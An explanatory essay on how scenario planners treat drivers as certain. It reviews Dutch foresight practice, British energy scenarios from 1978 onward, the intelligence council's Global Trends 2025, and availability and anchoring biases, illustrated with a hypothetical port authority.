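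The past record has some value as a yardstick, because many slow-moving drivers continue roughly as before and people who extend the record will often do better than people who ignore it. But the record is a better guide to what is likely than to what is possible. Thirty or forty years of data contain at most one complete 40-year period, so a futurist can learn very little from them about how widely such periods differ.

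Consultation narrowed the possibilities further. When the futurists were unsure, they asked colleagues and outside institutes, partly because they wanted support for their numbers. One futurist noticed that the extremes of the ranges disappeared as a result. Another was struck that they used consultation to reduce or remove uncertainty. A third thought it could also uncover uncertainties, but the researchers mostly saw people use it to settle questions.

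Suppose the port authority asks five experts how fast regional trade could grow, and each gives a range that seems possible.

| Expert | Lowest growth per year | Highest growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 4% |
| B | 1% | 5% |
| C | -1% | 3% |
| D | 2% | 4% |
| E | 1% | 3% |

The only range that all five accept is 2 to 3 percent. It excludes growth of 1 percent, which four of them thought possible. The values that at least one expert considered possible run from -1 to 5 percent, a range six times as wide. Asking a sixth expert can only shrink the agreed range or leave it unchanged, even if nobody learns anything new. Real discussions are less mechanical, and experts sometimes have good reasons to rule out an extreme value. The Dutch futurists also often found it hard to agree at all. Still, a group that looks for numbers everyone can support will tend to exclude the extremes.

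### Certainification

Van Asselt and colleagues suggest that these habits may lead to "certainification". In their account, futurists who know the future is uncertain become less tolerant of uncertainty as a project goes on, settle one doubtful matter after another, and finally present a definite account of the future. The researchers recognise that this lets people get on with their work, but worry that readers who understand the uncertainty will become annoyed, and that decision makers who trusted the reports will feel betrayed when they discover how uncertain the claims were. They offer all this as one possible outcome and did not measure it. Van Asselt and several colleagues return to the danger in *Foresight in action* (2010).

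Overconfidence is a fault in one person's judgement, but certainification can produce an overconfident report even if everyone who worked on it still has doubts. For example, one person adopts the official target, another checks the figure against the trend, a third narrows the range so that an outside institute will agree, and the report publishes the number without mentioning any of these steps. Teaching each of them about bias might not help much, since each may have judged the uncertainty quite well. Asking them to write down why a driver was treated as certain, and who had doubts, would probably help more.

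The Dutch study has limits too. The researchers don't claim that Dutch practice is representative, though Dutch futurists do take part in international projects and their environmental reports have served as a model for European ones. They present selected scenes without saying how often such things happened or how often a group kept a question open. They also went in looking for the habits Mesman had seen in hospitals, which made those habits easier to find than others. Like Bradfield, they did not compare the fixed drivers with what later happened, so the study doesn't show how many of the shortcuts led to a wrong answer. It does show that experienced people at influential agencies take these shortcuts, even though a typical study lasts more than a year and they have no exam to pass.

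Radical possibilities faded as the work went on in both studies, and this similarity adds some weight to the findings. The studies are not fully independent, because Bradfield filmed his students before the Dutch fieldwork but wrote his thesis after reading van Asselt's book.

### One set of axes, several meanings

Even the axes, the most visible result of the sorting, may mean different things to the people who use them. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006), in *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique*, followed futurists at the Dutch spatial planning agency for two years and found three coexisting views of the axes, as a backbone, a building scaffold or a foundation. Textbooks, by contrast, say that choosing two axes brings a team's different views of the future into line.

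Taken literally, these metaphors imply different rules for the drivers that are not on the axes. A backbone holds everything together permanently, so each story has to follow from its position on the two axes. Builders take down a scaffold once the walls are standing, so a writer could change a story later. A foundation supports what people build on it without determining every detail.

The difference would matter at the port, where the axes are the neighbour's terminal and the switch to new fuels. A team member who regards the axes as scaffolding might let trade growth fall to zero in one story because the plot leads there. A colleague who regards them as the backbone would correct this as an error, because trade is meant to be the same in all four stories. Bradfield similarly accepts the matrix as a starting point that a group can leave behind, but not as the frame for everything else,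 as his students used it. If the team accepts the correction and trade grows by 3 percent in every story, the port's managers will take trade growth as settled, although half the team may never have thought so.

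## How earlier scenarios' fixed drivers compare with what happened

*Energy scenario choices*, by Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues, is the fullest check of whether fixed drivers behaved as scenario builders expected. It compares twelve sets of British national energy scenarios from 1978 to 2002 with how the energy system developed.

The reviewers examined every British energy scenario, forecast and projection they could find from 1978 to 1985, and kept five exercises that had underpinned government policy or that other scenario builders had discussed. After 1985 the literature grew to more than a hundred references, so they kept only national exercises by government departments and other influential bodies. They stopped at 2002, partly because it was too early to judge anything newer. Many models of the period belonged to government or the energy industry, which never published the results.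 The twelve exercises they kept are therefore good evidence of what influential scenario builders, mostly in government, treated as settled, but they can't show how often scenario builders in general are wrong about what is settled.

### What twelve British energy studies held constant

In *Reflecting on Scenarios*, a working paper from the same project, McDowall, Trutnevyte and colleagues (2014) separate the factors that builders varied from the values they simply assumed. They point out that the assumed values drop out of sight when builders present their scenarios. Half of the twelve exercises looked like this:

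| Exercise | Varied between scenarios | Assumed throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Government Green Paper, 1978 | Nothing, as it had only one forecast | Growth of 2 percent, rising energy prices, few renewables |
| *Low Energy Strategy*, 1979 | Economic growth | Strong energy conservation, many renewables |
| Updated Green Paper, 1979 | Economic growth | High fuel prices, strong energy conservation, few renewables |
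| Birmingham Energy Model, 1982 | Energy conservation, nuclear power | High fuel prices |
| Renewable energy study, 1994 | Fuel prices, environmental concern, nuclear power | High economic growth |
| Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, 2000 | Energy conservation, nuclear power or carbon capture | Carbon emissions fall by 60 percent, many renewables |

A research institute wrote the *Low Energy Strategy* in reply to the government's 1978 paper. In 1979 the institute and the government each published two scenarios that differed in economic growth. The institute assumed a lot of renewable energy in both of its scenarios, while the government assumed little in both of its. Someone who read only one study would have taken either a large or a small role for renewables as certain, depending on the study.

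All twelve exercises assumed that the economy would grow steadily. The government's 1995 projections, for example, used growth of 1.75, 2.25 or 2.75 percent a year. Over twenty years, the economy would grow 41 percent at the slowest rate and 72 percent at the fastest, and it would not shrink at any point in any of the projections. Officials expected the projections to cover the likely outcomes, and for some years they did. Then the 2008 financial crisis helped push energy demand below all of the 1995 and 2000 projections.

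Scenario builders also wrongly treated fuel prices as certain. In the 1970s and 1980s they assumed that prices would stay high or very high, which is understandable after two oil shocks, but in 1986 the price of oil roughly halved. By 1995 officials varied the price, but only between 10 and 20 dollars a barrel. Oil averaged more than 90 dollars in 2008, over three times the top of that range even after adjusting for inflation. Only the 1994 study included price shocks.

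The *Low Energy Strategy* came fairly close on total energy demand but was wrong about what would drive it and which fuels would meet it. Scenarios from Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, struck people as extreme but came closer to actual demand than the government's 1979 forecast did.

### The change that nobody put in a scenario

During the 1980s and 1990s the British government sold the gas and electricity industries and opened their markets to competition. A state board had planned large coal and nuclear plants, but the private companies that took over these decisions had reason to prefer whatever they could build quickly and cheaply. According to Trutnevyte and colleagues, none of the scenario exercises of that time included this change. They also barely mentioned the decline of heavy industry, which cut energy demand and weakened the case for coal.

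The reviewers cannot tell why the builders left liberalisation out. The builders may have thought it would make no difference, or their models may have been unable to represent it. A modeller can raise or lower growth and fuel prices, but a model of costs and technologies has no variable for who owns the industry. Either way, the builders wrongly treated this driver as fixed, apparently by default.

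The omissions in the 1978 and 1979 studies are easier to excuse, because avoiding them would have meant foreseeing a policy that the government had not yet adopted. Few national scenarios came out between 1982 and 1994, when most of the change happened. But the modellers of 1994 and 1999 were working after the electricity industry had been sold, and neither their scenarios nor the structure of their model reflected the market that already existed. The first scenarios to vary how society is governed came from a government review in 2002, and the reviewers suspect that this only recognised a change that had already happened.

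Most exercises after 1997 instead treated the success of climate policy as certain. British emissions did fall, but partly because of recession, the loss of heavy industry and a switch away from coal to reduce local air pollution. Without these, the country might have missed its targets, an outcome hardly any scenario described.

### Why a scenario without nuclear power revealed the role of gas

The Birmingham Energy Model was the first large computer model of the whole British energy system. In models of this type, the researcher enters the demand for energy and a list of technologies with their costs and limits, and the computer finds the cheapest combination that meets the demand. When the list included nuclear power, the 1982 results favoured a switch from coal to nuclear. Other groups had begun to doubt nuclear power after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in the United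 States, and the Birmingham researchers also ran the model without it. Those results favoured gas for generating electricity.

No other scenario of the time anticipated this. People in the industry thought that coal was good enough for power stations and that gas was too valuable to burn in them. European rules had also restricted gas in power stations since 1975, but governments could reverse those rules, and they did so in 1991. Gas's share of British electricity rose from around 1 percent in 1990 to almost 40 percent in 2000.

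The scenario was right about gas because it assumed that nuclear power would disappear, which never happened. Removing nuclear power was still useful because it tested a second assumption that nobody had thought to question. Trutnevyte and colleagues call gas an "unexpected known" because engineers understood the technology well, but a consensus kept it out of the scenarios.

One success among so many scenarios could be luck, and the same scenario's forecast of energy demand, which had the steepest growth in the Birmingham set, was badly wrong. Still, the method is useful because a scenario builder can apply it without knowing which assumption is weak. The port authority, for instance, could write a story in which its own quays are unusable for a year and see which of its other assumptions depend on the quays.

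### Eighty later scenarios, and ten experts looking back

In *Decarbonising the UK Revisited*, Gharde, Larkin and colleagues (2025) at the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research institute, compared a later group of more than 80 scenarios, from 2002 to 2009, with the energy system of 2022. They estimated each scenario's energy demand for 2022 by drawing a straight line from its starting year to its picture of 2050. This is only an approximation, since some scenario builders may have expected change to start slowly.

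The energy that reached British homes, firms and vehicles fell from 147 to 116 million tonnes of oil equivalent between 2002 and 2022. Only one scenario, from the Tyndall Centre, came close to the lower figure. Most scenarios had carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air, working at scale by 2022, but British power stations still had none. Renewable energy grew more than tenfold, faster than in most scenarios. Every scenario still had coal power in 2022, with or without carbon capture. Britain was still burning a little coal that year, but it closed its last coal power station in 2024. The Tyndall Centre's 2005 scenarios had all kept coal until 2050.

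The centre campaigns for more ambitious climate policy and was partly judging its own work, so its conclusions about ambition deserve some caution. But its comparison uses published figures that others can check, and it reports its own mistake about coal.

To find out why the scenarios had missed so much, the centre held a workshop in February 2026 with ten experts in energy and climate research. The resulting report, by Gharde, Mander and colleagues (2026) and also titled *Decarbonising the UK Revisited*, consists of the experts' opinions and recollections. They were asked to explain the misses just after seeing a presentation about them.

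Several of the experts blamed the funders. A modeller recalled that government departments commissioned the early studies and brought their own framing. Others said that colleagues treated current patterns of growth and consumption as neutral but any departure from them as political. The Dutch futurists also found it easier to defend the existing trend. The experts' agreement is more interesting because they came from different fields, but they had all heard the same presentation.

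The workshop report also argues that if builders had simply been uncertain, they would have been too optimistic about some technologies and too pessimistic about others, in no particular pattern. Instead they overrated carbon capture, which suits existing industry, and underrated renewables and lower demand. This argument is weaker because scenario builders borrow each other's assumptions and models, so a single mistake about carbon capture can appear in dozens of scenarios. The pattern also has exceptions, since every scenario with the relevant data overestimated how much electricity transport would use by 2022, although electric cars disrupt existing industry too.

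### The intelligence council's list of certainties

Scenario builders rarely publish a list of what they consider certain, but the National Intelligence Council, the American body responsible for long-range intelligence analysis, did so in *Global Trends 2025* (2008). Its opening table sets "relative certainties" beside "key uncertainties". The council's chairman, Thomas Fingar, wrote in the introduction that "no trends are immutable", so the council did not mean certainty in Wack's sense.

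The table can be scored against the world of 2025 if the criteria are set first. A certainty held if its main claim was true in 2025, failed if the opposite was true, and is doubtful if the answer depends on the measure chosen. An uncertainty cannot turn out false because it is an open question, so it was rightly varied if nothing had settled the answer by 2008 and wrongly varied if something had. The five entries from each list below are paraphrased, and they leave out claims that almost nothing could have disproved, such as that terrorism was unlikely to disappear.

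| Relative certainty in 2008 | The world of 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A multipolar system is emerging as China, India and others rise | Power is more spread out, but analysts disagree about whether the system is multipolar | Doubtful |
| Wealth keeps shifting from West to East | China's share of world output rose from about 7 to 17 percent | Held |
| The United States stays the most powerful country but is less dominant | It stayed first and its lead over China shrank, but its share of world output rose from about 23 to 26 percent | First half held, second half doubtful |
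| Growth and 1.2 billion more people strain energy, food and water | World population rose by about 1.4 billion | Held, though "strain" is vague |
| The potential for conflict grows with change in the Middle East and the spread of weapons | Wars in Syria, Yemen and Gaza, and direct war between Israel and Iran | Held |

| Key uncertainty in 2008 | The world of 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the world completes a transition away from oil and gas | Oil and gas still supply more than half of its energy | Wrongly varied |
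| Whether mercantilism returns and global markets shrink | American tariffs reached their highest level since the 1930s, but world trade did not collapse | Rightly varied |
| Whether China and Russia move towards democracy | Neither did | Rightly varied |
| Whether fear of a nuclear-armed Iran starts a regional arms race | No other country in the region acquired nuclear weapons | Rightly varied |
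| Whether Europe and Japan overcome the problems of ageing populations | Both aged as expected, with mixed economic results | Doubtful |

Whether the entry on multipolarity held depends on what "emerging" means. The claim held if the word means only that power is spreading, but it is harder to defend if it means that several powers of similar weight now exist. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025* (2025) found elements of a world with one, two, many and no dominant powers, but called the shift towards more powers a fact. *Envisioning future international order* (2025), from the British policy institute Chatham House, calls China a peer competitor to the United States. The American intelligence community's annual threat assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ATA 2025 Unclassified Report* (2025), describes rivals promoting alternative systems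 to compete with the United States. This seems to support the council, but it is not an independent check because the council helped prepare the report.

The clearest example of a driver wrongly treated as uncertain is whether the energy transition would be complete by 2025. Power stations, pipelines and cars last for decades, and in 2008 it was already too late to replace enough of them by then. The council itself wrote that new energy technologies would probably not be widespread by 2025. The only uncertainty was how far the transition would get. The ageing of Europe and Japan is a mixed case, because it was already settled but the economic response to it was not.

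None of the five certainties failed outright, so they held up far better than the British energy scenarios' assumptions of steady growth and high fuel prices. This is partly because "emerging" and "potential" are easy conditions to meet, whereas an energy modeller has to enter a price, which can be plainly wrong.

The two lists also left out the pandemic, although *Textboxes*, a list of the study's text boxes, includes one on the possible emergence of a global pandemic. Covid-19 held back much of the world's trade and travel for almost two years, according to *Strategic Assessment 2025* (2025), published by the American military's National Defense University. Great-power rivalry nevertheless grew sharper. A reader who relied on the five certainties would have been right about the broad picture of 2025 but unprepared for the pandemic in 2020.

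### What critics have said about the series

The council has published such studies since 1997, and outside scholars have been more critical of them than this score suggests. Political scientist Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for measuring the accuracy of experts' forecasts, reviewed the series in *Foreign Policy* in 2012. In a passage reprinted in *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, they note that most experts barely beat chance when they predict events five years ahead; the council was looking 15 to 20 years ahead.

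One of their examples is the council's 1997 prediction that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010. It came true, but only because the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Whether that counts as a successful forecast depends on whether the council had reason to expect the invasion or some other cause of his fall.

The worst miss was about terrorism. According to The Washington Times (2012), *Global Trends 2015*, published less than a year before the attacks of 11 September 2001, predicted attacks on American facilities abroad but mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor an attack on American soil. Horowitz told the newspaper that people inside and outside government had noticed the growing threat from such groups in the 1990s, but lacked the imagination to see what it might lead to. The council identified the trend but missed its consequences, an easy error to make with a list of certainties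 because the list records only the trend.

Horowitz and Tetlock wanted the council to attach "explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities" to possible futures, as quoted in *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012) on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. That would have made the tables above much easier to score. James Wirtz and Roger George later assessed the 2025 study itself. According to the summary in Political Science Quarterly's *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (2022), they found several analytical biases in it, and intelligence scholars have spent little time studying why such estimates succeed or fail. The Nation's *The US Intelligence Community's New Year Wish* makes a more political complaint, that people hired to protect the existing order are badly placed to imagine a different one. The Tyndall experts said something similar about government departments, and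 nobody has tested the idea on the council either.

### Was the judgement bad, or only the outcome?

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. This hindsight bias affects every comparison in this section. Treating a driver as certain may have been reasonable at the time, even if the driver did not develop as expected.

Participants at the Tyndall workshop disagreed about whether it had been reasonable to expect carbon capture to succeed. A climate policy researcher said that the technology had mainly served to delay regulation, and that by 2024 it was storing only 0.03 percent of global fossil fuel emissions. An energy modeller answered that the expectation had been perfectly reasonable, because oil companies had used the technology for years to push more oil out of the ground and it was "basically just pipes and compressors". A specialist in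 carbon capture added that the term covers many different systems, some much closer to ready than others. The modeller also warned that current scenarios repeat the error with technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

Both sides can be right, because expecting something to succeed is different from building its success into every scenario. A scenario builder in 2005 could defensibly have given carbon capture a 70 percent chance of working at scale by 2022, but the remaining 30 percent chance that it would not was far too large to leave out of a set of scenarios.

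It is fairer to judge scenario builders by what people knew at the time than by what happened. If contemporaries with the same information wrote down an alternative, the builders could have included it. One of the Tyndall Centre's 2005 scenarios did without carbon capture, and another assumed that hydrogen fuel would fail. In 1979 a research institute had already described a growing economy that used less energy. Gas-fired power was also a familiar technology. Builders who ignored these possibilities can therefore be faulted for missing them.

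Other misses are easier to forgive because the information available at the time seems to have suggested a different outcome. One workshop participant recalled that authoritative reports in 2009 still predicted that offshore wind would remain expensive. Another suspected that, before European rules on pollution from power stations, many people would have doubted that coal use would fall so far. These recollections are not strong evidence of what people believed.

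A rough calculation can test the assumption of steady economic growth. Suppose that in 1978 a builder thought a recession began about one year in ten. The chance of getting from 1978 to 2000 without one was then 0.9 to the power of 22, or about 10 percent. Anyone who knew Britain's post-war history could have worked this out, and Britain went on to have two recessions in that period. The builders might reply that they never expected perfectly smooth growth and used an average to simplify the model. That is a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't help a government that plans its power stations on the results and never sees a scenario in which demand falls.

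The same caution applies to successes. The climate targets of the late 1990s and the *Low Energy Strategy*'s total for energy demand both looked right partly for reasons their authors had not given.

### How many certainties should turn out wrong

If builders are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 90 percent likely happen about 90 percent of the time, some of their certainties will fail. With *n* certainties, each with probability *p* of holding, the expected number of failures is *n* × (1 − *p*). For a list of ten, this gives:

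| Confidence in each certainty | Expected failures out of ten | Chance that none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 2 | 11 percent |
| 90 percent | 1 | 35 percent |
| 95 percent | 0.5 | 60 percent |
| 99 percent | 0.1 | 90 percent |

The last column assumes that the certainties fail independently. A builder who was 90 percent sure of each of ten certainties should expect one to fail. If that confidence was justified, three or more would fail only about 7 percent of the time, so that many failures would be a reason to suspect overconfidence.

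A short list of certainties gives little evidence either way about how well its makers judged them. If the council had been 90 percent sure of each of its five certainties, and that confidence was justified, all five would have held 59 percent of the time. If each was really only 70 percent likely to hold, all five would still have held 17 percent of the time. Seeing all five clearly hold would favour the 90 percent figure over the 70 percent one by about three and a half to one, and not all five clearly held. The council's table also gives no probabilities, so nobody can work out how many of the five should have failed.

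Drivers treated as certain often prove wrong together. High oil prices, growing energy demand and a continuing role for coal all become less likely if the economy shrinks. This dependence doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it makes a scenario builder more likely to have either none or several. For the same reason, the mistake about steady growth in the twelve British exercises is better counted as one widely shared mistake. Counting it twelve times would exaggerate how badly the builders judged their drivers in general.

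A scenario builder can also have too few failures, because the easiest way to get a perfect record is to list only certainties that could hardly fail, such as the survival of terrorism. Those give planners nothing to act on. Wack's oil shortage was valuable partly because many people would have disputed it. Judging a builder's record therefore requires knowing both how often the certainties held and how many well-informed people would have disputed them at the time. Nobody has collected the second figure for any of these studies.

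## Availability and anchoring in the choice of drivers

Past scenarios show which drivers their builders wrongly treated as certain, but they reveal much less about why. Bias could have produced these scenarios, but so could a lack of time, the need to follow a client's view or the limits of a model. Psychologists can separate such causes in experiments, where they know the right answer and can change one thing at a time. Of the biases they have studied, availability would affect which drivers people list in a scenario workshop, and anchoring would affect how much they vary each listed driver between scenarios.

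### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, define availability as estimating how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples or associations come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

One of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments used the letters K, L, N, R and V, which all appear more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Words that start with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place. Of 152 participants, 105 judged that most of the five letters appeared more often at the start. For each letter, the median estimate was that it came first twice as often as third.

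In another experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to very famous people of one sex, such as Richard Nixon, and 20 to less famous people of the other. When Tversky and Kahneman asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 of 99 listeners chose the sex with the famous names, which was the smaller group. Other listeners wrote down the names they remembered, recalling on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Measuring recall separately makes it possible to test whether availability explains the judgment. Without such a measure, a critic can blame availability for almost any forecast, including the dismissal of the recession by Bradfield's students.

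Neither experiment asked people to list the forces that will shape the future. Members of a scenario group who write sticky notes are listing the drivers they can recall, not estimating a frequency. Availability becomes a bias if they then assume that their list covers everything important, or rate a driver highly because it came to mind quickly.

### Which drivers reach the list

Frances O'Brien, who taught scenario planning at Warwick Business School, reviewed 15 years of the course in 2004, after more than 1,000 people had taken part. According to Wright and colleagues, O'Brien found that participants kept choosing exchange rates, interest rates and British economic activity as their uncertainties. They also concentrated on whatever the media were covering, such as terrorism, a habit that O'Brien called "future myopia". Other drivers never came up. The participants had grown up in peacetime,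 and their scenarios assumed peace would continue.

Participants assumed peace by default but let the recurring economic factors vary, which left less room for other uncertainties. Bias is harder to judge in the economic choices, because interest rates and exchange rates matter to most companies and a teacher's review of student work has no comparison group.

O'Brien changed the course in response. Participants wrote down factors alone before any group discussion, and the teachers encouraged them to consider extra headings such as competition and regulation. To challenge the idea that society is more advanced than it is, a teacher might ask who in the room knew someone unable to read or write. O'Brien reported a more diverse set of factors afterwards. Wright and colleagues have less faith in headings, because in their experience the resulting lists are general and contain little that participants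 did not already know. They recommend bringing in outsiders who see the problem differently.

Studies have linked news coverage to distorted judgements of risk. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which American students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many people died from each of 41 causes. They thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many. Two newspapers on opposite coasts had a similar slant. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers carried more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. After allowing for the true number of deaths, the correlation between people's estimates and the deaths each paper reported was 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues warn that the influence may run both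 ways, since editors also respond to what readers care about.

### Missing branches

A fault tree is a branching diagram that engineers use to break a failure down into its possible causes. In *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a branch is missing. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures to start a car came from each branch of a tree. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and one for "all other problems". Some groups saw a tree without three of the named branches. If they had noticed the gap, they would have moved the missing causes' share into "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues report the results, and the last column here is calculated from them.

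| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" should have received | "Other" received | Share of the missing causes that people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Students who saw the full tree gave "Other" 7.8 percent, and the last column shows how much of the necessary increase each group made. The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to what was missing as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics noticed 41 percent of what was missing and the students with the same tree only 16 percent. Still, the mechanics missed more than half of it in a subject they knew thoroughly.

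Participants could reasonably have trusted whoever drew the tree to include the main causes, although the instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover everything. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation by varying the credibility of the cover story. They also tested whether people were unsure which branch a cause belonged to, and whether the missing causes failed to come to mind. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguity about the branches added to it.

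A scenario group gets even less help than these participants did, because its grid has no branch for everything else. The teams writing the port's four stories needed ships to reach the quays, so they assumed, probably without noticing, that the channel would stay as deep as it is today. In doing so, they treated the dredging money as fixed by default.

Wright and Goodwin point out that planners in effect give an unrecognised threat a probability of zero. They cite a study of Scottish textile producers who saw other Scottish companies as their main competitors, although foreign companies were the greater danger. A group of those producers could have written many notes about competition and still have treated foreign competition as fixed.

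In the fault-tree research, people who saw a shortened tree also judged the car less likely to fail. A planning group that overlooks several drivers may similarly conclude that the future is more settled than it is. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judge a branch more important when it is shown as two separate branches. In a workshop, a topic in the news may produce five notes where a duller one produces one, and participants placing their coloured dots may take the five notes as a sign of importance. Clustering partly corrects for this, as when the port's group combined emission rules and new fuels into one cluster.

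### Starting from a number

People often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, found that the adjustment is typically too small, so different starting points lead to different estimates. They called this anchoring. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent for a group whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 percent for a group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

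Anchors can also come from people's own thinking. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The first group's median estimate was 2,250 and the second's was 512, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by too little. This task is closer to a scenario workshop than the wheel-of-fortune experiment is, since a planning group usually starts from a forecast that it made or chose itself.

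Availability and anchoring need different remedies, as the port's weakest assumptions show. Nobody listed the dredging money, and setting ranges more carefully would not have revealed the omission. The group did list regional trade, with 3 percent growth written on the note, but a longer list of drivers would not have made anyone question that figure.

Availability and anchoring can also work together. Slovic and colleagues quote research on flood plains, where managers seemed to treat the largest flood they had recently experienced as the upper limit on losses worth worrying about. The managers started from a flood they remembered and did not adjust far enough from it.

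### How a base case narrows an axis

Paul Schoemaker expects anchoring to make people underpredict change. His article in MIT Sloan Management Review opens with examples such as *Scientific American*'s 1910 statement that it was the "wildest exaggeration" to say the aeroplane would revolutionise naval warfare. Such examples are easy to find with hindsight, but so are examples of the opposite error. Steven Schnaars's *Megamistakes* (1989) collects forecasts of rapid technological change that never came. British scenario builders who expected carbon capture to succeed were not anchored on the present either, though they may have been anchored on official plans.

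The evidence is better on how people set the ends of a range. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for high or low values of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. Each value had to be so extreme that the participant saw only a 10 percent chance of the truth lying beyond it, but the truth lay beyond it 24 percent of the time. A range with both ends set this way should contain the truth 80 percent of the time but would contain it only about 52 percent. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from their best estimate and adjust it too little.

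They then gave the chosen values to another group and asked for the odds that each one exceeded the true figure. These participants started from the value they were given, or perhaps from even odds, instead of from their own best estimate. If the two groups had agreed, the second would have given odds of 9 to 1, but its median was only 3 to 1. Events to which this group gave an average probability of 34 percent happened 26 percent of the time, so it was too uncertain by 8 percentage points, whereas the first group had been too certain by 14.

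Suppose the port authority decides to make trade growth an axis after all, and the facilitator asks for two extreme but plausible outcomes. Everyone has been looking at a note with the figure 3 percent on it, so 2 percent seems too pessimistic and 4 percent too optimistic. The group settles on 2.5 and 3.5 percent.

| Trade growth | Regional trade in 2041 | Port's traffic without the neighbour's terminal | Port's traffic with it |
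|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 4.34 million | 1.45 million | 1.09 million |
| 3.5% a year | 5.03 million | 1.68 million | 1.26 million |

The authority would need the new berth in three of the four cases, and in the fourth the existing quays would be almost full. Trade now has its own axis, but the cases vary it so little that the group has learned hardly anything about what happens if trade falls short of expectations. British officials varied growth just as narrowly in their 1995 energy projections, although nobody knows whether anchoring was the reason.

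The facilitator could instead ask for the odds that growth will average less than 1 percent, and then the odds that it will average more than 5 percent. Judging by the second group, the answers may exaggerate the chance of extremes, but for a planner that is usually less harmful than underestimating it.

### Drivers that multiply

A small adjustment from the present does most harm when a driver grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each period. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria ran what seems to be the first published experiment on how people extend such growth. Willem Wagenaar and Han Timmers later restated the result in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. If a quantity grows by a factor of *e*<sup>*b*</sup> at each step, people continue the series as though the factor were *α* × *e*<sup>*βb*</sup>. *α* was 1 or slightly more,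 and *β* was typically below 0.2, so people behaved as though the exponent were less than a fifth of its true size. With *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.2, people would predict one doubling where there are five.

At the port, this would affect the axis for new fuels. Suppose that 100 ships in the region use such fuels in 2026 and that the number doubles every three years, reaching 3,200 by 2041. Someone whose intuition followed the formula would expect 200, and someone who added the first year's increase of 26 ships every year would expect 490. A group that set the "fast" end of its axis at 600 ships might think it was being bold, but it would have planned for less than a fifth of what the trend implies. The trend may not last, since the number of ships is limited and doubling needs a cause like any other driver. But the group would not have rejected the trend for those reasons, because it would not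 have seen how large the number becomes.

The error is small for slow drivers. If someone adds the same number of containers each year instead of compounding at 3 percent, their forecast of regional trade in 2041 is 4.35 million instead of 4.67 million, about 7 percent lower.

Later experiments found the same underestimation, with some variation:

- Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that only about a quarter of participants who saw the series as numbers extended it correctly. People did considerably better with decreasing series.
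- Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) showed 521 people scatterplots. The participants extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential growth when the points scattered around the curve. They did so whether they pointed to a position or gave a number.
- For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), participants estimated coronavirus cases for each of the previous five days in March 2020. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent.

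People's accuracy with straight lines suggests that this is not simply anchoring. If they always adjusted too little from the latest value, they would fall short on straight lines too. Instead, they seem to treat a curve as something closer to a line. Either way, a scenario group keeps a fast driver too close to its present level, but the remedy differs. Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing people more of the series did not help. Schonger and Sele, in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), found a much smaller bias when they described growth by its doubling time instead of its growth rate. The note on the port's wall should therefore read "doubles every three years" instead of "grows 26 percent a year", although the two mean the same thing.

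### Where the biases enter a workshop

Few researchers have linked particular biases to particular steps of the scenario method. Schirrmeister, Göhring and Warnke do so in *Psychological biases and heuristics in the context of foresight and scenario processes* (2020), drawing on research and their own practical experience. They ask whether each bias hinders or can help the process, and then suggest changes to the method. They discuss tendencies such as pressure to conform within a group and people's habit of underestimating how much the future will change.

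The account below applies their approach to the steps of intuitive logics. It is an inference from the experiments, because nobody has measured these effects step by step in real workshops.

| Step | How availability could hinder | How anchoring could hinder | How either could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing drivers | People write about what is in the news | A figure on a note becomes the starting point | Outsiders recall different things |
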